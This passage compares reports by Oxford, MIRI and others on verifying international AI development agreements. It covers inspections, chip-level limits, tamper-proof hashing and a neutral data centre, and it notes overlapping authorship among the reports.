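In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues try to answer this question under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that rules will have to cover secret military and intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 MIRI report, also makes a pessimistic assumption, that well-resourced states will try to cheat.

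| | Harack and colleagues | MIRI's *Mechanisms* |
|---|---|---|
| Possible at once | Pooling resources for a shared goal, and sharing chips or knowledge if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras |
| Soonest new hardware | Devices outside the AI chip, perhaps after several months of focused work | One version of the flexHEG guarantee processor, designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips |
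| Rules on what data centres compute | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Probably feasible, but most methods need years of research |
| Hardest case | Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons | Properties of a model that evaluations can't yet measure well |

The reports differ most in what they propose using in the meantime. MIRI's report argues that access can often substitute for technology, so a state that admits inspectors can begin before anyone has built a secure chip. Inspectors can also limit what chips can do, for example by letting groups of 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer text requests but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

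Harack and colleagues rely more on new equipment. They describe two ways to produce hashes that a host can't later change. One uses the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips, and the other puts devices in the network, much as Cankaya proposes. In both, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together would examine the underlying data. Cankaya prefers a sealed room in each host's data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets have to leave the building. However, each room adds another place where secrets could leak.

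The Oxford report also suggests running both methods at once, because they have different roots of trust. A state that distrusts Nvidia's keys could rely on the network devices, and a flaw in one system wouldn't discredit the evidence from the other. But both methods monitor only known data centres. States would need satellite images, intelligence and records of chip sales to find the others.

For technical verification, "a few years" is an estimate of what serious effort could achieve, and both reports say that it depends on political will. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both chip-based and external devices until research advances substantially, and they regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closer to ready. These studies share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford and MIRI reports, and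 Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues' paper. Cankaya also thanks Scher and Baker for their comments on the draft.
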